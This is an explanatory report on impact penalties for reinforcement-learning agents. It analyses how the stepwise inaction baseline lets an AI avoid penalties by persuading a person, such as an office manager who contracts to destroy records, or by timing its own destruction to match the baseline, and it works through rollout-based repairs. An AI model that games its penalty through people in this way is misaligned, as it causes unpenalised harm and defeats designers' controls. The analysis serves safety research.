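# How an AI can avoid an impact penalty by influencing people first: the stepwise inaction baseline and its repairs

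## Impact penalties and the baselines they use

An impact penalty is a deduction from an artificial agent's reward that grows with how much the agent changes its surroundings. Researchers developed it for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Such an agent disregards anything the reward leaves out. If a robot earns reward only for carrying a box across a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path, the robot will break the vase. The designer could add a rule about vases, then one about scratched furniture, but the list would never be complete. An impact penalty removes the need for such a list by penalizing change in general.

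An impact penalty compares the actual state of the world with a reference state called the baseline. A common choice of baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. This baseline can miss effects that the agent brings about through people. If the agent has already persuaded someone to do something, that person will do it whether or not the agent now acts. The deed and its consequences then appear in both the actual state and the baseline, so the agent isn't penalized for them. Designers still had good reason to choose this baseline, because two simpler ones had problems of their own.

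### The penalised reward

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, a paper from the AI company DeepMind, gave the agent a reward of this form at each time step:

r(s, a) − β · d(s; s′)

Here r(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s, and s′ is the baseline. The deviation measure d(s; s′) gives how far the actual state is from the baseline, and β sets the penalty per unit of deviation. Most baselines are defined using a noop, the action of doing nothing for one time step, as if someone had switched the agent off.

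*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) divides the reward that a designer would ideally write into a part for the task and a part for how to behave in the environment whatever the task. The environment part is much harder to write because it has to cover everything that could go wrong outside the task. People have mostly arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so leaving things roughly as they are is a rough substitute for that part. However, a penalty on change alone doesn't distinguish harmless or welcome changes from damage. An agent can also stay close to the baseline and still do its task badly. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) separates two uses of a do-nothing baseline: measuring an agent's impact, as in research on side effects, and measuring how well the agent performs, as in other research.

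Krakovna and colleagues chose a penalty over a prohibition because a penalty is less strict. An agent whose task is to make an omelette has to break eggs, which nobody can undo, so a strict rule against irreversible change would prevent it from making the omelette. With a penalty, the large reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, whereas the small gain from walking through a vase does not outweigh the penalty for breaking the vase. This only works at a suitable β. The agent breaks the vase if β is too low and does nothing if it is too high. Lindner and colleagues warn that a designer who lowers β in steps until the agent starts working can go directly from a value at which the agent does nothing to one at which it causes damage.

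The 2018 paper's most useful contribution was to treat the baseline and the deviation measure as separate choices. Earlier methods had combined them, so when an agent misbehaved, it was hard to tell which one had caused the problem.

### Two ways to measure deviation

The simplest deviation measure is a distance. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, who set out an early version of the low-impact approach in 2017, compared the values of a set of variables describing the world. A distance is the same in both directions, though, so an agent pays as much for preventing an accident as for causing one. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead:

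d(s; s′) = Σₓ max(C(s′; x) − C(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over every possible state x of the world, and C(s; x) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. The agent is penalized for each state that it could have reached from the baseline but can now reach less easily or not at all.

A world containing only two vases has four states: both whole, only the left broken, only the right broken, and both broken. From a baseline with both vases whole, the agent can reach all four. After breaking the left vase it can reach only two, so the penalty is 2. After breaking the right one too it can reach only one, and the penalty rises to 3. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, reaches its maximum when the first vase breaks, so breaking the second adds no penalty.

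In this example C is 1 if the agent can reach the state and 0 if it can't. Krakovna and colleagues also define a discounted version, in which C gets smaller the more steps the agent needs to reach the state. Under that version even reversible changes incur some penalty, which mattered in the experiments.

Attainable utility replaces the count of reachable states with a set of other goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, defined the penalty for taking action a in state s as

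Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, noop)|

where Qᵢ is the most that the agent could expect to score on goal i if it took the action in question and pursued goal i from then on. In words, the agent pays for any change, up or down, in how well it could pursue a range of goals other than its own. The goals need not be sensible ones. Turner and colleagues generated them at random and found that as few as five were enough to curb side effects, presumably because an action such as wedging a crate into a corner gets in the way of many goals at once. They charged for gains as well as losses with shutdown in mind. An agent that dodges its off-switch becomes more able to pursue nearly everything, and a penalty on losses alone would let that pass. They also divided the sum by a scaling term, so that its size would not depend on the arbitrary units of the random goals.

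The penalty in the attainable utility formula compares each action with the noop. Turner and colleagues chose this baseline to address faults in two earlier ones.

### From the starting state to stepwise inaction

The starting-state baseline is the state of the world when someone first deployed the agent. It is easy to obtain, since the designer needs no model of what might have been, and it suits a world in which nothing changes except through the agent. Most worlds are not like that. The hands of a clock move, and people eat their lunch. Krakovna and colleagues use the case of a person in a restaurant where dishes of sushi travel past on a conveyor belt. When the person eats the sushi, the starting state is gone for good, and the penalty rises although the agent had no part in it. The agent can avoid the charge by taking the dish away before the person gets to it. This is interference: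 preventing changes that other people or processes would have made, in order to avoid a penalty. (Where the agent stops other people in particular, Turner's word is clinginess.)

To prevent interference, the designer can compare the current state with the initial inaction baseline, which is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start of the episode. In the restaurant, the person would have eaten the sushi without the agent too, so the agent isn't penalized for the meal, and taking the dish away now counts as a deviation. The drawback is that this baseline requires simulating a history that never happened.

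A different fault appears when the task is to prevent something. Suppose a vase on a conveyor belt will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken. A whole vase is therefore a deviation from the baseline, and a distance measure penalizes the agent at every step while the vase stays whole. With ten steps left and a penalty of 1 per step, leaving the vase in safety brings a total penalty of 10. The agent does better to lift the vase off, collect the reward, and put it back on the belt to break. This is offsetting, in which an agent undoes its own effects to return to the baseline, including effects that the task was meant to have. Lindner and colleagues trace it to designers rewarding the act that marks success (the vase leaves the belt) but not the result that made the act worthwhile (the vase is whole),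 so the penalty can work against that result.

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to stop this. It is the state that would have followed had the agent done nothing instead of its last action. The comparison starts afresh from wherever the agent now is, and the imagined history never stretches back to the beginning. On the vase belt it works out as follows:

- When the agent lifts the vase, the alternative is that the vase stays on the belt. Lifting it is a deviation, and the agent pays for it.
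- At the next step, the alternative to acting is that the vase stays where the agent has put it. Leaving it there costs nothing.
- Putting it back on the belt would be a new deviation with a new charge.

So the penalty counts each effect only once, and the agent has no reason to reverse it. The agent also has no reason to interfere with the sushi, because a noop lets the dish travel on and the person eat it, and the penalty for a noop is always zero. But an action whose effects show only later will look harmless at the moment of comparison, so Turner and colleagues suggest simulating some steps ahead.

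Neither inaction baseline is safe in every setting. A driver who does nothing on a motorway will crash. Krakovna and colleagues observe that, under initial inaction, an agent driving a car would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in it, because the default outcome is a crash that spills the coffee anyway. The agent likewise receives no penalty for any other harm that the baseline already contains, whatever caused it. Lindner and colleagues consider the danger greater under stepwise inaction, because that baseline is always calculated as if the agent had stopped acting at the previous moment, when the car was already moving.

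Lindner and colleagues also doubt that offsetting is always a fault. If an agent going out to the shops leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the hall. Closing the door offsets the effect of opening it, and anyone would want the agent to do so. Under the stepwise baseline with look-ahead, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce that penalty. They conclude that the field still lacks a baseline that permits useful offsetting and rules out the perverse kind. That seems right, and it means that the stepwise baseline avoids offsetting by ignoring how the present situation came about.

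Turner and colleagues say the stepwise baseline is also an attempt to account for the responses of other agents, including humans. As people adjust to what the agent has done, their adjustments become part of the state from which the next comparison starts.

### What the gridworld experiments tested

The evidence for these claims came from gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of square cells. Krakovna and colleagues trained agents by tabular Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table of estimates of the total future reward for each action in each state and updates it with experience. They calculated the penalties with full knowledge of each environment. Besides the reward, they kept a score, hidden from the agent, that measured how well it did what the designer wanted.

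In the Box environment, a box blocks the way to a goal worth 50 points, and each move subtracts 1 point. The short route pushes the box into a corner, where nobody can retrieve it, and the hidden score deducts 10 points for that. The short route therefore scores 35, and the longer, careful route scores 43. The agent's reward leaves out this deduction, so the short route earns 2 points more than the careful one, and the impact penalty has to offset that advantage.

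Vase and Sushi share a conveyor belt that advances one cell after each action, in episodes of 20 steps. The agent can push the object off the belt by stepping into its cell. This earns 50 points in Vase and nothing in Sushi, where the hidden score is 50 if the human gets to eat. The designers wanted an environment that would expose bad incentives created by the penalties themselves, and they explain on a Future of Life Institute page that an agent with no penalty behaves correctly on the belt.

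The 2018 results below are averages over five runs. "Reset" is a penalty for losing the ability to return to the starting state.

| Deviation measure | Baseline | Box | Vase | Sushi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | Initial inaction | pass | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | Starting state | pass | pass | fail |
| Distance between state variables | Initial inaction | fail | fail | pass |
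| Distance between state variables | Starting state | fail | pass | fail |
| Reset | Starting state | fail | pass | fail |

The results in the Sushi column depend only on the baseline. Every agent with the starting-state baseline took the dish away, and every agent with initial inaction left it. The results in the Box column depend only on the deviation measure. The reset penalty reaches its maximum as soon as the box moves in any direction, so it is the same whether or not the move can be undone. The distance measure also gives the same penalty for a push into the corner as for a push to the side. With relative reachability, the agent took the careful route for values of β from 0.05 to 2.

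The Vase results are less tidy. With the initial inaction baseline, the distance measure produced offsetting: the agent rescued the vase and then put it back on the belt. Relative reachability with the same baseline did not, because an agent with a whole vase can still break it. Every state reachable from the baseline therefore remains reachable, and the penalty is zero. The deviation measure was hiding a fault in the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues expected the fault to return if C were discounted and the episodes were long, since breaking the vase takes a few steps and the small penalty for those steps would add up. Turner and colleagues later ran the discounted version on a similar belt, and their agent put the vase back.

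Turner and colleagues also compared baselines while keeping attainable utility as the deviation measure. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent interfered by stopping a pallet that was on its way to a human. With initial inaction, it left the pallet alone but put the rescued vase back on the belt. With stepwise inaction, it did neither, and it also passed the other three environments. They expected relative reachability to pass all five as well if it used the stepwise baseline and penalized gains as well as losses. Krakovna and colleagues adopted the stepwise baseline in a 2019 follow-up paper.

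So the case for the stepwise baseline is good for interference and offsetting, at least in worlds this small. The experiments provide almost no evidence about people, although two of the environments seem to be about them. In Sushi, the human's meal is a fixed rule of the program, which counts the dish as eaten when it reaches the end of the belt. The agent can move the dish out of his reach, but it cannot talk to him, make him a promise or give him a reason to order something else. In the environments that Turner and colleagues used, one human paces back and forth and disappears if the agent bumps into him, and another waits for the pallet. None of these humans makes a choice that depends on what the agent did earlier. A penalty that ignored the later acts of people whom the agent had persuaded would therefore have produced the same results in Sushi, Vase and Box.

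Researchers soon tested these methods in larger worlds. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner and co-workers applied the attainable utility penalty to large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. They found that penalizing changes in the agent's ability to achieve a single random goal was enough to avoid many side effects. These worlds contain no people, so the experiments did not test whether an agent would avoid the penalty by influencing people first.

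The stepwise baseline is still in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) adopts it on the grounds that it penalizes each action only once and never penalizes inaction. In the paper's gridworld, the agent should rescue a person trapped in a water vat without needlessly smashing other vats, and the trapped person never moves.

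## How a person's influenced choice enters the baseline

The loophole appears once the agent can talk to someone who can change their mind, which no one in those gridworlds could do, and a single message is enough to create it.

### The archive example

An AI manages an office and earns reward for freeing floor space. One room is full of paper records. The AI could destroy them itself, but it writes to the office manager and recommends getting rid of them.

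- At step 0 the AI sends its message.
- By step 1 the manager has signed a contract with a disposal firm.
- At step 4 the firm's movers destroy the records.

The AI does nothing after sending the message. The deviation measure depends only on the records, which count as 1 while intact and 0 once they are not. The penalty at each step is the difference between this count in the actual state and in the stepwise inaction baseline.

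| Step | Actual state | Stepwise baseline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract signed, records intact (1) | No message, no contract, records intact (1) | 0 |
| 2 | Contract in force, records intact (1) | Contract in force, records intact (1) | 0 |
| 3 | Contract in force, records intact (1) | Contract in force, records intact (1) | 0 |
| 4 | Records destroyed (0) | Records destroyed (0) | 0 |
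| 5 | Records gone (0) | Records gone (0) | 0 |

The two states differ only at step 1, when the contract exists in just one of them, and the measure doesn't count contracts. From step 2 on, the baseline starts from a world in which the manager has already signed. The movers arrive at step 4 whether or not the AI acts at step 3, so the loss of the records appears in both states and cancels out.

If the AI destroys the records itself at step 0, the actual count at step 1 is 0 and the baseline count is 1, so the AI receives a penalty of 1 at that step and none afterwards. The records are lost either way, but the total penalty is 1 if the AI destroys them and 0 if it persuades the manager.

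A larger penalty weight β makes matters worse, because it favours persuading the manager over destroying the records directly. Suppose that freeing the floor earns a reward of 10. Destroying the records then brings 10 − β, persuading the manager brings 10, and leaving the records alone brings 0. Raising β above 10 will stop the AI from destroying the records itself, but no value of β makes leaving them alone the best plan. The only advantage of destroying them directly is that it frees the floor three steps earlier. If the AI discounts future reward by 1% per step, a reward of 10 three steps later is worth about 9.70, so persuasion is the better plan as soon as β exceeds about 0.30.

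This happens because the stepwise baseline penalizes each change only once, which is also what made it attractive. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the revised version of their paper, that the penalty applies when the change happens. The records are destroyed at step 4, so the penalty would apply then, but by that step the AI has already made their destruction the default.

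### When the AI does the deed itself

In the archive example, other people destroy the records. In the loophole's second form, the AI itself carries out the act at the moment when the person would have done so anyway.

Suppose the manager has signed and the movers are due at step 4. At step 3 the AI sends its own machines to shred the records, perhaps because the machines clear the room more thoroughly. The records are gone at step 4 both in reality and in the baseline, because the movers would have come. The penalty is therefore 0, even though this time the AI alone destroyed the records.

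The timing has to be exact. If the machines finish one step early, the records are missing at step 3 while the baseline still contains them, and the AI gets a penalty of 1. Alex Turner relied on a similar requirement in 2018, when he considered an agent that might hide its own damage behind an asteroid that was about to hit the Earth. He argued that it could not, because it would have to damage the same objects in the same way at the same time step as the asteroid. His argument is much less reassuring when the AI itself prompted a contract, because the contract specifies which objects will be destroyed and when.

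The default need not come from a person, and in the spilled coffee example it was a car crash. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (posted by Victoria Krakovna as Vika, 2020) gives a case in which the agent itself creates the dangerous default. A car earns a reward for reaching the end of a straight road. Once it has accelerated, it keeps its speed unless the agent acts. Further on, there is a red light and a pedestrian is crossing. If the agent does nothing, the car hits the pedestrian, so the collision is in the baseline and driving on incurs no penalty at that point. Braking would depart from the baseline, and the agent would probably be penalized for it.

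The same reversal occurs in the archive. Suppose that at step 3 the AI changes its mind and gets the manager to cancel the contract just in time. At step 4 the actual count is 1 and the baseline count is 0, so the AI receives a penalty of 1 for saving the records, whereas it would have received none for letting them be lost. A measure that penalizes only losses would remove the penalty for saving the records, but it would still give the AI no reason to try.

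### What the loophole needs

Small changes to the example close the loophole, and they show what it depends on.

The AI avoids the penalty only if there is a gap of at least one time step between the influence and its effect. If the manager read the message and shredded the records at once, so that they were gone by step 1, the baseline for that step would still contain them. The penalty would be 1, the same as if the AI had destroyed them itself. The designer chooses how long a time step lasts, so whether a quick reaction escapes the penalty may depend on a technical choice that has nothing to do with people.

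The manager's commitment also has to persist while the AI is idle. A more hesitant manager might cancel the contract unless the AI writes again at step 3. The baseline for step 4 then branches off before that second message, so in the baseline the manager cancels and the records survive, and the AI is penalized 1 for their loss. The AI therefore can't avoid the penalty by using a person it has to keep pushing, at least if the last push comes right before the loss. A signature is useful because it turns a passing opinion into a commitment that goes ahead without further pushing, and a standing order or a public promise would do the same.

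Lastly, the measure must give little weight to the person's change of mind. If a signed contract counted as much as the records, the AI would get a penalty of 1 at step 1, and persuasion would not reduce its total. If the contract counted for 0.2, persuasion would add a penalty of only 0.2 and would still be the plan with the lower total.

More sophisticated measures may penalize the contract without a special rule. Relative reachability, for instance, depends on which states the agent can still reach. If nobody can cancel the contract, the AI can no longer get back to an office with its records and no contract, so the penalty appears as soon as the manager signs. But if the AI could write again and talk the manager out of the deal, it could still reach every state it could reach before, and the undiscounted version would give no penalty at step 1, even if the manager never actually cancels.

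Changes to what people know or believe are harder to penalize than a signed contract. Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) point out in *Epistemic Side Effects* that what people know or believe is largely unobservable, and that the reward functions in common use depend on the state of the environment and not on anybody's beliefs. If the AI had only convinced the manager that the archive was a waste of space, and he had signed nothing yet, most measures would not have registered the change.

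### Why a person differs from a conveyor belt

The one-step comparison misses delayed effects of every kind, not only those that pass through people. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase is still whole at the next comparison, and when it breaks two steps later, it also breaks in the baseline. Krakovna also gives the example of a vase dropped from a high-rise building, which is intact while it falls. In a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, a post about subagents, she writes that a stepwise baseline without look-ahead fails to penalize any delayed effect, whether or not the agent builds a helper.

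The numbers in the table would therefore stay the same if a switch replaced the manager's signature and a slow conveyor belt replaced the movers. The difference between the manager and a machine becomes important when a designer tries to repair the penalty.

The designer can predict what happens to a vase on a belt from the belt's length and speed, but predicting what the manager does requires a model of how he will take the message, whom he will ask about it and whether he will stick to his decision. Like a subagent, the manager can deal with obstacles. If the disposal firm goes bankrupt at step 2, he can hire another, and the plan continues without further help from the AI. He may also have powers that the AI lacks, such as the authority to sign for the company, so by influencing him the AI could bring about things it could never do directly.

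The manager is also entitled to make this decision. If he reads an honest summary of the costs and decides to clear out his own archive, it is far from obvious that the AI should be penalized for the result, although nobody objects to penalizing an agent for what a belt does to a vase. An AI penalized for every decision people made after hearing from it would have a reason to tell them nothing useful. The stepwise comparison was partly a response to this difficulty.

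### No deceit is needed

Everything in the AI's message could be true. The archive does take up a room, and the office might well be better off with the space. To choose this plan, the AI only has to prefer a plan worth 10 to one worth 10 − β. It doesn't have to intend to avoid its penalty, or know that it is doing so.

Lindner and colleagues define the side effects they study as those that would remain even if an oracle supplied the best possible policy for the given reward. The archive loophole fits this definition, and better training would make the AI more likely to find it. An agent that learned by trial and error wouldn't need a concept of persuasion. Over many episodes, it would find that sending the message tends to be followed by a free room and no deduction, and it would send the message more often.

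True information can also do harm. Klassen and colleagues imagine a virtual assistant whose user, Bob, wrongly believes the mall is closed. The assistant corrects him, so Bob goes to the mall during a pandemic and catches the disease.

They also ran a small experiment of this kind in a simulated kitchen. A robot cooks a meal and leaves, and then a person comes in to use the fridge. One cupboard contains expired food that the person doesn't know about. If the robot leaves the cupboard open, it saves a step, but the person sees the food, can't see that it has expired, and eats it. The person loses 3 points for the extra time and 5 for getting sick. A robot with an ordinary reward left the cupboard open, and so did one whose reward included the person's prospects but treated the person as able to see everything. Only a robot whose reward allowed for the person's limited view took the extra step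 to close the door. The researchers wrote the person's behaviour by hand and did not test a stepwise penalty. But as in the archive, the robot told no lie, and the harm came from what the person did after the robot had finished.

### Turner's three counterfactuals

Turner described the problem in the same 2018 post that proposed comparing step by step. He was trying to repair whitelisting, his earlier measure, which penalized an agent for any change to objects that was not on an approved list. This gave the agent an incentive to stop other people from making such changes too. Turner wanted a rule that penalized the agent only for effects it was responsible for.

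He modeled the problem as a game between a human and a machine, where the human can stand for everyone else. He assumed that the machine predicts everything perfectly and that effects are separate items that can be listed. In simplified notation, let h be the human's plan, m the machine's plan, and ∅ doing nothing. Then effects(h, m) is the set of all effects, immediate and later, of carrying out both plans. A minus sign between two sets removes from the first whatever also appears in the second.

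In the one-off case the machine makes a single choice and then stops. It pays for

effects(h, m) − effects(h, ∅)

which is everything that would not have happened had it done nothing. Turner's illustration is a panel with two buttons, one of which destroys a city for a tiny gain. If the same formula is used for the archive, the AI pays for the records, since without the message the manager would have signed nothing.

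Turner thought this formula failed in longer games because it doesn't account for the human's right to change their mind in response to the machine. His next two formulas deal with that. The versions below are reconstructed from his definitions and prose, and the originals may have looked different.

In the stationary case both players act repeatedly, but earlier actions don't alter which actions are available later or what those actions do. The machine pays for

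effects(h, m) − effects(h|m, ∅)

where h|m is what the human would do after observing the machine carry out its plan. The machine does nothing in the comparison, yet the human behaves as if it had acted. This is the point at which the influenced choice enters the baseline. In the archive, the manager of the comparison world signs the contract as though he had read a message that nobody sent. The records are destroyed on both sides, and the AI pays nothing for them.

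Turner objected that this second formula still penalized the machine for too much. Suppose the machine pushes a vase to the left and the human then decides to break it, which is possible only because the vase has moved. In the comparison, the vase never moved, so the human's blow breaks nothing. The vase is therefore broken only in the actual outcome, and the formula penalizes the machine for the human's decision.

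The iterative case covers worlds in which earlier actions do affect later ones, and it produces the stepwise comparison. Let mₜ mean that the machine follows its plan for the first t steps and then does nothing, and let hₜ mean the same for the human. The machine pays for

effects(h, m) ∩ ⋃ₜ [effects(hₜ, mₜ) − effects(hₜ, mₜ₋₁)]

For each step t, the part in square brackets compares two simulations that differ only in whether the machine acts at that step. The union sign ⋃ collects the differences over all steps. The intersection (∩) with the first term keeps only the effects that occur when both players complete their plans. Turner added this condition because of an agent that pushes a vase off a table and then catches it. A simulation that stops the agent halfway contains a broken vase, but no vase breaks in reality. The number of simulations grows with the number of steps, not the number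 of people.

Stopping the human's plan at step t is the least certain part of the reconstruction. It follows from Turner's statement that the human's own effects are not penalized. If the human kept reacting in the simulations, the machine would again be penalized for the vase the human chose to break.

In the archive example, the first pair of simulations differs in whether the AI sends the message. The manager hasn't read it yet and takes no further part, so the records survive in both. In every later pair, both simulations include the message and everything the manager does in response. The destruction of the records therefore never appears in only one simulation of a pair, and the AI again receives no penalty for it.

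Turner pointed out this consequence himself. A machine that can manipulate the human can make the human cause the damage, through threats or more direct coercion, and the measure is then useless. He saw a trade-off between this problem and clinginess.

### Krakovna's comments

In her comments under the post, Krakovna liked the step-by-step formula but thought that an incentive to work through humans could be very bad. She described a different trade-off from Turner's. The stepwise comparison removes the incentive to offset but creates one to manipulate. Comparing with inaction from the start removes the incentive to manipulate but creates one to offset. In the archive example, the records would be intact at steps 4 and 5 if the AI had done nothing since step 0, so the initial inaction baseline penalizes the AI by 1 at each of those steps. Krakovna wondered whether some combination of the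 two baselines could avoid both faults.

After more thought she concluded that manipulation was only part of the problem. An action's delayed effects are already in the baseline by the time they happen. Her example was the vase on the conveyor belt. Whitelisting would catch it only if the list forbade putting a vase on the belt, and whoever wrote the list would have to know that this belt breaks vases. In a vase factory the same belt carries vases to the next stage of production, so forbidding the move would make no sense. Writing the list would require accurate causal knowledge about each task, which she thought was a lot to ask. An agent could also cause its impact through chains of events too complicated for anyone to model.

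Turner agreed that the criticism applied to his post as written, but explained that he had meant both simulations in each pair to continue indefinitely after step t, so that the comparison would include later effects. Under this reading, the machine is penalized for putting the vase on the belt, because the belt keeps moving in both simulations and the vase breaks in only one. The formula still exempts the manager's later decisions. Penalizing the agent for those as well requires simulations in which people go on reacting to what the agent has done.

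## Inaction rollouts and the delayed effects they catch

An inaction rollout is a simulation of this kind. It starts from a chosen state and runs the world forward with the AI doing nothing, while other people carry on in the light of whatever the AI has already done. Krakovna and colleagues run rollouts in pairs to mend the stepwise baseline. After each action, the procedure is as follows:

1. Take the actual state and the stepwise baseline state, which differ only because of the AI's last action.
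2. Simulate the AI idling from each of them.
3. Measure the same quantity along both simulated futures, and penalize the action for the difference.

When an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase breaks in the rollout from the actual state but not in the rollout from the baseline, so the agent is penalized for the breakage as soon as it puts the vase down. When the vase later breaks, the breakage occurs in both rollouts, so the agent isn't penalized again.

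In the archive example, the rollout from the actual state begins with a signed contract, and the movers destroy the records at step 4. In the rollout from the baseline, the manager never received a message, and the records stay where they are.

### The rollout value

Each rollout produces a series of measurements, and the penalty needs a single number. Krakovna and colleagues take an average that gives less weight to later steps:

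RV(s) = (1 − γ) · Σₖ γᵏ · V(sₖ)

RV(s) is the rollout value of state s, and sₖ is the state after k idle steps from s, where k runs from 0 to infinity. V is whatever the designer wants to measure, such as how easily the agent could reach a particular state or the best score it could get on some other goal. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1, so a quantity that stays at 1 forever has a rollout value of 1.

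For each quantity, the penalty depends on RV(s′) − RV(s), where s′ is the baseline state. The designer decides whether to count only losses or both losses and gains, then adds up the results over all the quantities.

In a deterministic world, where each state and action lead to exactly one next state, software can compute the rollout value one step at a time:

RV(s) = (1 − γ) · V(s) + γ · RV(I(s))

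Here I(s) is the state after one idle step. The recursion printed in the paper has an extra factor of 1 − γ on the second term, which looks like a slip because it doesn't follow from the definition. With that factor and γ = 0.9, a quantity that stays at 1 forever would have a rollout value of about 0.11.

Neither Krakovna and colleagues nor Turner and colleagues apply rollouts to a person the AI has influenced. The archive calculations from here on are this report's own application of their definitions, and they are arithmetic, not experimental results.

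Let V be 1 while the records are intact and 0 once they are gone, and let γ be 0.9. From the actual state at step 1, the records survive at steps 1, 2 and 3 and are gone from step 4 on. The rollout value is therefore

0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 0.271

If the rollout starts from the baseline state, the records survive forever, so the rollout value is 1. The AI's penalty for sending the message is the difference, 0.729. Without rollouts, the stepwise baseline gave no penalty for the message.

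At step 2 the contract is in force in both the actual state and the baseline. Both rollout values are 0.19, so the difference is 0. The difference is also 0 at every later step, so the AI is penalized only once, for sending the message.

Relative reachability gives the same figures if V measures whether the AI could still reach a state with a full archive. Without rollouts, this measure showed no change at step 1 as long as the AI could still talk the manager out of the deal. The rollout simulates the AI staying idle past its last chance to do that, and from step 4 it can no longer reach a state with a full archive.

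### One future moment or all of them

Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single later moment. In the archive example, the measured difference depends on which moment the designer picks. Two idle steps after step 1, the movers haven't come yet, so the difference is 0. After a third idle step, the records are gone from only one rollout, so the difference is 1.

This method is simple to compute, as Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge, but it misses delayed effects that occur after the chosen moment. It can also miss effects that end before then. If the disposal firm took the records away at step 4 and returned them at step 7, a comparison at step 9 would show a full archive on both sides. The rollout value covers every step, so it would register the three steps when the records were gone.

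The two methods differ less than they seem to, because Turner and colleagues measure the best score that an agent could still achieve on a goal, which already reflects some of what happens next. Suppose a contract provides for the records to be destroyed at step 12. If nobody can cancel it after step 8, a comparison at step 9 will show that the AI can no longer achieve a goal that needs the records at step 12. If the AI can still cancel it at step 9, the comparison may show no effect.

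The single comparison at step 4 gives the full penalty of 1, whereas the rollout value gives 0.729 because the loss is three steps away. Destroying the records directly carries a penalty of 1, so persuasion is still penalized less. This may give the AI a reason to prefer persuasion, depending on how it discounts its reward.

Suppose the AI uses the same γ of 0.9 for both. A reward of 10 that comes three steps later is worth 7.29, so persuading the manager is worth 7.29 − 0.729β, where β is the penalty weight. That is 0.729 times the 10 − β that the AI gets from destroying the records directly. Both plans stop being worthwhile at β = 10, and below that the AI gains more by destroying the records itself than by persuading the manager.

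If the reward is discounted by 1% per step, as before, but the rollouts still use a discount factor of 0.9, persuasion is worth about 9.70 − 0.729β. The AI prefers persuasion for any β between about 1.1 and 13.3. The mismatch leaves part of the loophole open, although a β above about 13.3 now protects the records, which no β could do without rollouts. Krakovna and colleagues use the same γ for both, and this calculation is a good reason to do so.

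### An identity for the total charge

In any deterministic world, as in the archive example, the rollout differences add up to the whole difference between what happened and what would have happened if the AI had never acted.

Let s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on be the states that actually occur. The stepwise baseline at step t + 1 is the state after one idle step from sₜ, so s′ₜ₊₁ = I(sₜ). Let G be the discounted value of the actual course:

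G = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · V(sₜ)

The value of never acting is RV(s₀), since a rollout from the first state is precisely a history in which the AI stays idle throughout. The derivation starts by rearranging the recursion for sₜ:

(1 − γ) · V(sₜ) = RV(sₜ) − γ · RV(s′ₜ₊₁)

Multiplying both sides by γᵗ and adding over all t turns the left side into G:

G = Σₜ γᵗ · RV(sₜ) − Σₜ γᵗ⁺¹ · RV(s′ₜ₊₁)

The first term of the first sum is RV(s₀). Moving it to the left leaves two sums that pair off step by step:

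G − RV(s₀) = Σₜ γᵗ⁺¹ · [RV(sₜ₊₁) − RV(s′ₜ₊₁)]

When the AI does nothing at step t, the actual next state is the baseline state, so the bracketed term is zero. The entire difference therefore comes from steps at which the AI acted, even if a person later carried out the deed.

In the archive, the records count as 1 at steps 0 to 3 and as 0 afterwards, so G = 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) = 0.344. Never acting is worth 1, so the difference is −0.656. This equals 0.9 × −0.729, the only non-zero term on the right. The extra factor of 0.9 appears because the AI acted at step 0, while the identity measures the difference from step 1, when the two states first diverge.

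The other courses of events from the archive example give a further check.

| Course of events | Rollout difference for the action at step 0 | Rollout difference for the action at step 3 | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI destroys the records itself at step 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.900 |
| AI sends the message, then idles | −0.729 | 0 | −0.656 |
| AI sends the message, then shreds the records just as the movers are due | −0.729 | 0 | −0.656 |
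| Hesitant manager needs a second message at step 3 | 0 | −1 | −0.656 |
| AI sends the message, then gets the contract cancelled at step 3 | −0.729 | +1 | 0 |

The hesitant manager would have cancelled the contract if the AI had stayed silent after the first message, so that message has no lasting effect in a rollout and adds no penalty. The whole penalty falls on the second message. The AI cannot lower the total penalty by splitting its influence into several messages or by finishing the job itself when the movers are due.

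The identity is a special case of a standard result in reinforcement learning, the performance difference lemma. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, used it to study how far a learned policy (a rule for choosing actions) might fall short of the best one. Their lemma compares any two policies, here called new and old:

value of new − value of old = 1/(1 − γ) · E[A(s, a)]

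The advantage A(s, a) is how much better it is to take action a in state s and then follow the old policy than to follow the old policy in s as well. E is the average over the states and actions that occur under the new policy, with later ones discounted.

Suppose the old policy is to do nothing, the new policy is whatever the AI actually does, and the reward in each state is V. The old policy's value from a state is then that state's rollout value. The advantage of the AI's action at step t is γ · [RV(sₜ₊₁) − RV(s′ₜ₊₁)], and the lemma becomes the identity. Kakade and Langford prove the lemma by the same cancellation of neighbouring terms. Because their lemma is about averages, it also covers worlds with randomness, provided each rollout value is averaged over the possible futures.

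### Why penalties don't refund a repair

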